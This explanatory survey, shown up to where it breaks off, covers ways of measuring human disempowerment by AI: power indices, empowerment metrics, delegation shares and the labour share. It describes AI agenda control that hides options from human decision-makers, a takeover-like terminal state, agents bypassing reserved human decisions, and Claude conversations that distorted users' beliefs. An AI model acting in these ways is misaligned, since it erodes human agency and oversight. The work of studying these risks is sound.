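An AI system can also control a committee without having a seat on it. Suppose five councillors have to choose between a library, a swimming pool and a car park. Two prefer the options in that order. Two prefer the pool, then the car park, then the library. The fifth prefers the car park, then the library, then the pool. In head-to-head votes, the library would beat the pool three to two, the pool would beat the car park four to one, and the car park would beat the library three to two. If an AI system selects two of the three proposals for a vote, it determines the winner by choosing which one to leave out. Its Banzhaf power is still zero, because it has no vote, and each councillor still has 20%.

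Political scientists argued over the same problem in the European Union, where the Commission proposes laws and ministers from the member states vote on them. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that even sophisticated power indices cannot account for who sets the agenda. Their critics conceded this but replied that the indices are suited to designing institutions before anyone knows what the issues will be. Garrett and Tsebelis answered in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, in the same issue of the journal, that the results would then depend heavily on how one divides up the possible states of the world. Omitting the agenda-setter matters less under some assumptions about the Commission's behaviour, because the indices then come close to the results of a full strategic analysis.

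### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on related ideas from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. The metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are people.

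The table applies these ideas to the five-seat committee, counting AI seats that vote together as one member.

| AI seats | AI share of seats | AI Banzhaf power | Each person's Banzhaf power | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 16.7% | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

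The last column shows something that the Banzhaf figures do not show directly. When AI holds two seats, the three people still have a majority, but they can win without the AI only if they all agree. Any one of them can give it the victory by voting with it.

In this model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, as when a bank stops employing loan officers. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that hold decision-making power, as they did on the committee. The third is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide, as in the example of the library and the pool. In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options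 the AI had excluded.

The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee reaches it when AI takes the third seat. Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring how far a society is from this state. Besides the loss of skills, Boudreaux gives two reasons why people might be unable to return from it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, and removing them from all the institutions that rely on them would be costly.

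On this definition, however, rule by a monarch who decides everything also counts as a terminal state. So does a jury that has to be unanimous, since only all twelve jurors together can decide. The number of coalitions measures how concentrated power is, but telling whether humans hold that power requires looking at who is in the coalitions. The model therefore provides a set of indicators that have to be read together rather than a single number.

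The model can include agenda control if it counts no group of people as decisive for an option that an AI system can exclude. To measure agenda control, though, an investigator would have to find out what the AI had left out, perhaps by comparing its shortlists with the full list of proposals. That is possible for planning applications but much harder when an AI assistant drafts the list of options itself.

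Moon and Boudreaux conclude that the erosion of agency can be measured across many kinds of decision. This is plausible for boards, courts and committees, which have members and written rules, but less so for an economy, which has neither. For practical use, Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

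Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This assessment would not need a theory of power. For example, a hospital could switch off its triage software during a drill and see whether the staff could still put patients in the right order.

### What one person can bring about

Another approach measures how much of the future depends on what an individual does. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced such a measure in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to have the option.

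Formally, empowerment is

𝔈 = max I(A; S)

where A is an action, S is the state that the person later observes, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so it describes what the person could do and not what they are likely to do. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. Someone who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits. If four of the doors are locked she has 2 bits, and if she can reach only one room she has none.

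Klyubin and his co-authors gave money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees, and the sugar around a bacterium as examples of what the same formula could cover. It applies this widely only because it leaves out what anyone wants. A decorator who can paint a wall in any of 1,024 shades has 10 bits of empowerment, while a president who can choose between war and peace has 1 bit. The decorator's figure also depends on the resolution, because it counts every shade as a different result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) includes the resolution and the time horizon among the choices needed before empowerment has a value.

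People can also be wrong about how much control they have. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing may believe she is changing the lights when they run on a timer. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control someone could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control they believe they have. A survey that asks people whether they feel in control of their lives measures only subjective empowerment.

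Calculating objective empowerment requires knowing every available action, every distinguishable result, and the probability that each action leads to each result. These probabilities must describe what the actions cause, so records of which actions and results usually occur together are not enough. The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly with the number of steps. In the simple maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent has five possible actions at each step, which makes nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty.

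### Power over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the person's current state, and R is a goal, expressed as a reward for each possible state. V* is the greatest total reward the person could obtain from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over goals drawn at random. The formula subtracts R(s) because the person has no control over the state they start in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

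For example, suppose each state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Someone who is stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. Someone who can move at once to either of two states, and stay there, will take the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4, and with k states it is k/(k + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

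These values depend on how often each goal is drawn. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal were to be in a dead end, the dead end would have the most POWER. They therefore prove only that if one situation's options include a copy of all those in another, the situation with more options has more POWER at least as often as it has less, across all the ways of shuffling rewards among states. There may be no such result for two situations that each offer something the other lacks.

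POWER also assumes that people make the best possible use of their options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post that suggests trying formal measures of this kind, gives the example of an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person would not be particularly empowered, but their POWER would be enormous because it is calculated as if they knew what the buttons did and made perfect decisions.

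Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, try to allow for such limits. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, estimate how likely a person is to reach each possible goal, given that people make mistakes, follow habits and have expectations about one another. A person's power in bits is then

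W = log₂ Σ V_g^ζ

where V_g is the probability of reaching goal g, and the sum includes every goal the person might have. Someone who can be certain of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, two certain options give 1 bit, whereas four options that each work half the time give 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is 0 bits.

More options can even reduce a person's power on this measure, because people make more mistakes when they have many options to choose from. With ζ = 2, power is highest at about e^β − 1 options, where β represents how reliably the person picks the right one. For β = 3, that is about 19 options.

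### One figure for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham also combine individuals into an aggregate, which makes their work the most direct attempt at a single number for human power. In a revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the form of the aggregate from a list of axioms:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h)

I_h is the power of person h in bits, and ξ sets how much weight the measure gives to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1, the value used in their 2025 experiment, and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses her last choice and drops to 0 bits, her term rises to 1. The sum then exceeds 1 and P is negative, however much power the other person gains. But if there were two other people instead of one, each starting with 1 bit, raising both above 2 bits would make up for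 her loss.

Many readers would reject that exchange, and a larger ξ would rule it out. Heitzig and Potham call ξ and five other parameters normative. Choosing ξ means deciding how much one person may lose for the benefit of others, a moral choice that averaging temperatures by area doesn't require.

Population size creates another difficulty. If the population doubles and everyone has the same power as before, the sum doubles and P falls by 1 bit when ξ = 1, as much as if every person lost half of their options. Dividing the sum by the number of people could remove this effect, but the figure would then rise whenever someone with very little power died. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to raise issues in population ethics when applied in very large settings.

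The aggregate also leaves out parts of what political theorists mean by power. Heitzig and Potham say that they did not investigate people's capability to influence the power of others, which is close to Dahl's subject. The aggregate also omits Lukes's third face of power, the shaping of what people want. The metric counts every possible goal equally, so if an AI system changed people's goals without changing their ability to reach any possible goal, their score would stay the same.

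Calculating the metric requires a model of how the world responds to every combination of actions, a list of possible goals, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. Nobody told the robot where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger settings.

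### Why a society has no reading

A society is far larger than the grid. Just 30 people with 10 options each can produce 10³⁰ combinations, and the calculation needs the probable results of each. Temperature avoids this problem because a thermometer responds directly to the average motion of air molecules, so meteorologists do not have to simulate each one. The main obstacle to measuring power is that it concerns what people could do, whereas most records show only what they did. If nobody in a country strikes, the workers may be content, or they may be unable to strike without losing their jobs.

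The measures also disagree in small artificial environments where researchers know every detail. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compared three quantities in randomly generated one-step environments: empowerment, individual power in Heitzig and Potham's sense, and how much a person's path reveals about their goal. The values were correlated, but the measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

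For example, if each button in a lift takes the passenger to a different one of eight floors, she has 3 bits of empowerment whether or not the buttons are labelled correctly. But if every label is wrong and she trusts them, she never gets to the floor she wants, so her ability to reach her goals is zero. Better data would not make the two measures agree, because they define power differently.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much users' goals influence what happens, which a company could calculate from the logs of a working AI system. The bound depends on the gap between how often users get what they are trying to get and how often they would have got it by chance. It could be useful for a travel-booking assistant, provided that someone knew what the users wanted, but it would not measure how much influence the same people have over their government.

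### When one number can represent an ordering

Suppose researchers solved these problems within each area of life and could measure human influence in the economy and in politics, each on its own scale. To represent both by a single number f, they would need f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when society x has at least as much human influence overall as society y. Such an f can exist only if the ordering of societies by human influence is *complete* and *transitive*. It is complete if, for any two societies, one has at least as much influence as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z. These conditions are sufficient for a finite number of societies, but infinite sets need a further technical condition.

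Temperature satisfies them because anyone can, in principle, put two objects in contact and see which way the heat flows. Measures of influence in separate areas give only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Consider three possible states of one country:

| State | Influence in the economy | Influence in politics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
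| C | 40 | 70 |

B is worse than A because people have less influence in both areas. If the country moves from A to C, people lose economic influence and gain political influence, and the data don't determine whether they have more or less influence overall. The same is true of a move from B to C. A simple average puts C above B, at 55 against 50. If the economy counts three times as much as politics, C falls to 47.5 and ranks below B. Either calculation ranks all three, but only because someone has decided how many points in politics are worth one in the economy.

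Future research might settle some of these cases. If historians found that people with political influence usually won back lost economic influence, but that people with economic influence rarely won back lost political influence, that would be a reason to prefer C to B. Such evidence would not necessarily give an exact exchange rate between the two kinds of influence, but it would help rank some of the cases that the ordering leaves unranked.

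Adding more areas creates more gaps. If influence in each area were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, two areas would move in the same direction half the time, three a quarter of the time, and ten once in 512 cases.

### If one cause moves every area

Believers in gradual disempowerment have good reason to reject the assumption of independence. Kulveit and colleagues trace the losses in every area to one cause, AI's replacement of human work and thinking. If they are right, most countries will never be in a state like C, and a number only has to rank the societies that actually occur. If human influence falls in every area at once, those societies can be ranked from more influence to less, and the choice of average matters little, as it does when the whole Earth warms.

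People used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists understood heat, so advocates of a single number can reasonably argue that measuring power need not wait for a complete theory of it. Measurement may help the theory develop. But thermometers became useful when different instruments gave similar readings of the same thing, and the formal measures of power do not yet agree that well, even in computer simulations.

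A common cause would show that people in one country had less influence than ten years earlier. But it would not show whether a mostly economic loss in one country was larger than a mostly political loss in another, or whether one loss was twice as large as another.

It is also unclear whether such a cause is at work. Boudreaux said his agency had in many ways grown with AI, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. The theory of Kulveit and colleagues even allows for a period in which political influence rises while economic influence falls, because people who lose economic standing tend to turn to politics and their campaigns might succeed for a few years. A combined number might hardly change during those years, although they could be the best opportunity to prevent a lasting loss. Only separate figures for each area would show this shift.

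## The share of decisions delegated to AI

Power may be too hard to measure directly, but researchers can often find out who made a decision. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed economic metrics include the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises. In early 2025 they thought that algorithms had taken over only a small part of economic decision-making, in areas such as product recommendations, trading and logistics. Tracking the *delegation share*, the fraction of decisions that AI systems make, would show how quickly that is changing.

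### What counts as one decision

The share is a ratio:

D = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if an AI system makes decision i and 0 if a person makes it, and wᵢ is the weight of that decision. If every weight is 1, D is a simple count. Both sums depend on a list of decisions, so whoever compiles it needs a rule for what counts as a decision.

Suppose a firm's AI places a million advertising bids in a year, worth $2 million in total, while its board makes ten decisions worth $500 million in total. AI then makes 99.999% of the firm's decisions by count and 0.4% by value. If the bids count as one decision because they all carry out one advertising plan, AI made one decision out of eleven, or about 9%.

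Counting decisions can miss the changes that matter most. If the board handed all ten of its decisions to the AI, the share by count would rise by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The share can also rise when people have lost no control. In a warehouse where the AI and the staff each make 50 decisions a day, a software update might make the AI reorder stock every hour instead of once a day. The AI would then make 1,200 decisions a day and its share would jump from 50% to 96%, but the staff would still make the same 50 decisions.

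Kulveit and colleagues limit their measure to major decisions, which would exclude most of the trivial ones. But a threshold of, say, $10 million would also exclude every advertising bid, and together those bids might determine who sees a job advertisement. A rule that an AI system applies a million times can have a large effect even if each application is trivial.

Money has a natural unit and suits the proposal to track unsupervised spending, but it can mislead as a measure of delegation. An AI system that pays a company's invoices moves large sums without choosing how much to pay or to whom. The same dollars can also be counted twice, once when the marketing director approves a $2 million budget and again when the AI spends it.

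Another option is to weight decisions by how hard they are to reverse. Suppose the board could recover $450 million of its $500 million by selling assets and cancelling contracts, but none of the advertising money could be recovered. AI would then account for $2 million of the $52 million that can't be recovered, or 3.8%, almost ten times its share of all the money. This weighting better reflects the worry that people will permanently lose influence. Weighting by consequence would reflect it better still, but it requires estimating what would have happened if the firm had chosen differently.

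| Weight of each decision | AI's share in the example | What the compiler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.999% | A log of everyone's decisions, and a rule for separating them |
| Equal, with all the bids as one plan | 9.1% | The same log, and a rule for grouping decisions |
| Money committed | 0.4% | Payment records that show who chose each payment |
| Money the firm could not recover | 3.8% | The cost of undoing each decision |
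| Consequence | Unknown | An estimate of the result of a different choice |

Companies log what their software does, but hardly any of them log what their managers decide. Anyone calculating the share would therefore have a much better count of the decisions delegated to AI than of all decisions.

The numerator is also a problem, because AI can settle a decision without formally making it. A chief executive who signs whatever an AI system recommends would count as a human decision-maker. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an adviser's measured power must be zero if the advice has no effect and must equal the power of someone acting directly if the person advised always complies. Applying this standard to a company would require knowing what the chief executive would have done without the advice.

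### What agents could take over

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, avoid the problem of defining a decision by using tasks instead. Their Agent Delegability Index covers AI agents, which are systems that can use software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal. It starts from 18,796 descriptions of tasks in O*NET, an American database of what people in each occupation do. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task at one of four levels:

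- Level 0: an agent cannot do or speed up any substantial part of the task.
- Level 1: a person does the task, with AI helping along the way.
- Level 2 (partial delegation): an agent can do substantial parts alone, but a person still has to do an essential step or check the work.
- Level 3 (full delegation): an agent can do the whole task if someone gives it the goal and the necessary access.

When the two models disagreed, as they did on about a third of the tasks, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower level. They weighted each task by its importance and frequency within an occupation, and each occupation by its number of workers, across 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers. By this measure, tasks at level 2 or 3 take up 35.2% of the world's task time, and tasks at level 3 take up only 2.5%. The 35.2% includes the whole of a task even if an agent can do only half of it. They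 estimated that agents could take over 29.5% of working time.

The share of decisions partly or fully delegated to AI is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people farm or do other manual work that software cannot do. Full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Shorter tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity, and longer ones tend to include at least one step that needs a person.

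About 82% of managers' work is at level 2 or above, the highest of any major occupational group, but very little is at level 3, because the models usually left the final decision to a person. An agent could therefore do much of a manager's work without making any of the decisions that a delegation share is supposed to count.

The headline figure also depends heavily on which model rates the tasks. Sonnet's ratings alone give 35.3%, and Haiku's give 51.4%. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet placed 37.6% at level 2 or above under neutral instructions, but 56.8% when told it was a coding agent with tools. People who rated 300 of the tasks produced a higher figure than the two models' combined rating, 45.7% against 36.7%. The published margin of error, from 33.9% to 36.7%, reflects only the choice of tasks and is far too narrow to cover these differences.

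The index measures what agents could do with the technology of October 2026, whether or not anyone uses them for it, so it would stay at 35.2% even if every government banned AI agents. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call it an upper bound on delegation. A firm may keep a person on a task because agents cost more than local wages, because its computer systems are not connected, or because nobody will take responsibility for the result.

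### What agents do now

Several studies come closer to measuring actual delegation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) distinguishes what AI can do, what people have available, what they use, and what they commit to AI. It estimates what people commit to AI from files on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in which they describe the agents they have set up. Setting up an agent for a task is better evidence of delegation than asking a chatbot about it, but these descriptions do not show how often the agent runs or how much depends on its work.

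Usage logs record what agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to rate 998,481 actions that agents had taken through its service for software developers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Anthropic says its sample over-represents agents that take many small steps, just as a count of decisions would over-represent the advertising bids. The company also could not tell whether some of the actions, including financial trades, were real or simulated.

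A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to counting decisions. An AI model read about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and listed the meaningful decisions in each. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

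Claude's overall share of decisions depends on how they are grouped. If a typical session contained 5 planning decisions, of which Claude made 30%, and 20 execution decisions, of which it made 80%, Claude would make 17.5 of the 25, or 70%. Grouping the same execution decisions into 5 larger ones would lower its share to 5.5 out of 10, or 55%. The separate figures for planning and execution are more informative than either total because they show that people mostly chose the goal and left the method to Claude.

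The logs also show that delegation is increasing. An earlier *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

But a company can change the measured share on its own through a default setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic announced this default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and for most of its Claude apps in October. A delegation share based on users' approvals would have jumped, although many users had made no new choice about how much to delegate.

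Surveys cover more companies but usually count organisations rather than decisions. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). A company that lets an agent approve one kind of contract counts as much as one that lets agents run whole departments. In another survey, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, according to Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). Yet PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers surveyed limited their agents to looking things up.

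The differences are especially clear in finance. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, so about 58% of firms had autonomous agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also covered individual uses of AI. Only 2% of these were fully autonomous, and about 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The British figures are older, but they also count uses of AI rather than firms. If every bank had 50 uses of AI and one of each bank's uses was fully autonomous, 100% of banks would have autonomous AI, but only 2% of uses would be autonomous.

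Small changes in wording or in who responds can also affect survey results. Plumb reported in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026) that the share of companies that let agents change live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Some companies may have become more cautious, but such a large drop in one month suggests that differences in the sample also contributed.

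In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of one software organisation, 32 of 33 people said their agent could carry out actions such as editing files. On a different form, which also asked about human control, only one of ten people said the agent acted unsupervised, and four were unsure.

### Why adoption is not disempowerment

Even a perfect measure of the share of decisions delegated to AI would not show whether people could still take back control of them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* extends this objection to all measures of AI adoption, because they do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. For example, many people would see it as a gain if everyone used AI to write all their code.

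Anthropic's study of coding sessions supports the objection. An expert's instruction led Claude to take about 12 actions on average, compared with about 5 for a novice's. Experts were also about twice as likely to end a session with clear evidence of success. So the people who delegated most per instruction also knew most about the work and were best able to get what they wanted. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which weakens the evidence, but nothing in it suggests that delegation left the experts with less control.

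Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they are concerned with a different kind of loss. An expert who directs ten agents may have more control over her work than ever, while the nine coworkers her employer no longer needs have lost their bargaining power. This is a good reply, but the delegation share does not measure that loss, because it would be the same if the nine coworkers had moved to better jobs.

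The forum post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular industry. Researchers could also test whether users can predict what a system will do, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. In one of the post's examples, an artist is empowered if she can produce the picture she has in mind. Prompting an image generator is often more like choosing among pictures that someone else has made. A commenter added the example of the piano, which lets composers write music they could never compose with their voices alone. Counting what people delegate to machines would not distinguish the piano from the image generator.

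### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* tries to make this distinction using conversations with Claude. Under its definition, people are *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

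For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI system could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or subtly pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife. It could also write a public comment for her that does not express her view. If the comment said exactly what she thinks, she would have delegated the same amount of writing, but this would not be disempowering by the study's standard.

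Conversations rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude models screened 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated this potential in the relevant ones, from none to severe. In a test, over 95% of model ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then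 regretting it. These two figures are probably underestimates, because many people would not return to the conversation to describe what happened.

Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for health and for society and culture. A delegation share based on the amount of AI use would therefore give the most weight to software development, where the rate was lowest.

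Programmers could still face gradual disempowerment despite the low rate for software, because a programmer whose employer no longer needs her may not count as situationally disempowered. The definition also excludes most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

The upward trend in potential disempowerment comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate of potential disempowerment rose sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who gave feedback may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

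Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This weakens the forum post's suggestion of asking people whether they feel disempowered, since someone who has adopted a false belief may be satisfied. The study covered only single conversations with one company's chatbot, so it could not follow what happened to people afterwards. According to the study, the rates should not be treated as precise estimates.

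### Comparing the share with temperature

The delegation share would probably pass the common-cause test, at least as a measure of AI use. Across 101 countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of work that agents could do and the actual use of Claude per working-age adult. As agents improve, the delegation share would probably rise in most places at once. But even if AI use rises worldwide, people could lose influence in some places and gain it in others.

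How robust the share is depends on whether the list of decisions stays the same. The different levels in the advertising example would matter less if they all moved together. If the list and the weights were fixed and AI never gave back a decision it had taken over, they would never move in opposite directions. In practice the list changes all the time, as it did when the warehouse AI began to reorder stock every hour. Climatologists avoid this problem because the Earth's surface stays the same size.

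*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes something similar to a fixed list. It would track which important go/no-go decisions the leading AI companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run, deploy a system internally or shut down an agent, and whether agents bypass these limits. If a company reserved 20 decisions one year and only 15 of the same 20 the next, the change would be clear no matter how many small choices its agents had made. Such a list has to be short enough to check, so it would miss influence that people lose through decisions nobody thought to include.

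The share's main weakness is that it is only loosely linked to harm, as the contrast between coding and personal conversations shows. Policy can change the share much more directly than it can change global temperature. If a government required a person to decide certain cases, the share would fall within months. But nobody can yet estimate how much influence people would keep as a result, especially if officials simply followed an AI system's advice.

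Independent measurement is also rare. In the most detailed studies, Anthropic supplied the logs and its models rated them. The Agent Delegability Index also uses Anthropic's models, so its agreement with data on Claude use may partly reflect similarities in how the models assess which work suits them. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that there are not yet globally comparable data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI. Financial regulators may be the first to provide a regular outside check. The Bank of England and the FCA have extended their 2026 survey to AI agents and expect results by the end of the year, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Burges Salmon, 2026). If they repeat their question about fully autonomous uses, they can compare the result with the 2% they found in 2024.

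## The labour share of income

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income paid for work rather than as returns on capital, such as profits, interest and rent. Governments already publish it, and it could show whether the economy still depends on human work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work, so a large and lasting fall in the share could be a sign that firms had found something else to do that work.

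The formula is

s = W / Y

where W is everything paid for work, including benefits, and Y is the total income from production. If a bakery has $500,000 left after buying flour and electricity, and pays its staff $300,000, its labour share is 60%. Dividing both W and Y by hours worked gives hourly pay over the value of an hour's output, so the share falls whenever that value grows faster than pay.

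The labour share has much better data than the delegation share. The main American series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), goes back to 1947. Britain's Office for National Statistics also publishes a labour share, most recently with *Labour productivity, UK* (2026). Most countries follow a common set of United Nations accounting rules. Employers have to report wages to tax authorities, so statisticians do not depend on an AI company's logs.

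### What counts as pay for work

The level of the share still depends on several accounting choices. Suppose a country has an annual income of $100 billion. Employees receive $50 billion and the self-employed $10 billion. Another $15 billion only covers depreciation, the wear and ageing of equipment. Housing brings in $8 billion, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and the remaining $17 billion is profit and interest.

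| How the compiler defines the share | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay divided by all income | 50% |
| Count self-employed income as pay | 60% |
| Leave depreciation out of income | 58.8% |
| Leave housing out of income | 54.3% |
| Count $2 billion of share awards as pay instead of profit | 52% |
| Make all four changes | 80.5% |

Self-employment income is hard to divide between labour and capital because nobody records how much of a plumber's income comes from her work and how much from her van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour for their labour as employees do. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that this method accounted for about a third of the decline in the published US labour share over the previous quarter-century.

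Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a boom in AI data centres adds to depreciation and can lower the labour share even if the owners are no richer. Housing can also lower the labour share for reasons unrelated to automation. The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for most of the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich countries, once he had subtracted depreciation. Share awards matter most in technology companies, where they can make up much of an employee's pay.

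A compiler can avoid some of these problems by keeping one definition and tracking changes in the share, much as climatologists track temperature anomalies. But this fails if the economy changes in ways the definition handles badly. For example, if a company dismissed its drivers and rehired them as contractors, total employee pay would fall although the same people were doing the same work.

### A record low

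The American labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began. It stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports a share of 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. The share has since fallen by 11 percentage points, more than twice the width of the old range.

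The decline continued in the third quarter, when the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Another official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The two measures of workers' share differ in level because the Bureau's series, which begins in 1947, covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of self-employed people's pay, while the other covers the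 whole economy and leaves that pay out.

The global decline has been much smaller. The International Labour Organization estimated that workers received 52.4% of the world's income in 2024, about 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. The American and global figures use different definitions, but the gap between the two declines is probably too large for definitions alone to explain.

Short-term changes in the labour share can be misleading. Between the first and second quarters of 2026 it fell from 53.7% to 52.8%, about as much as in the whole year to that point. The first-quarter figure had already been revised down from the 54.1% that Hiring Lab reported, which was itself a record low. That revision of 0.4 points is nearly half of a year's decline at the recent pace.

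### How automation changes the share

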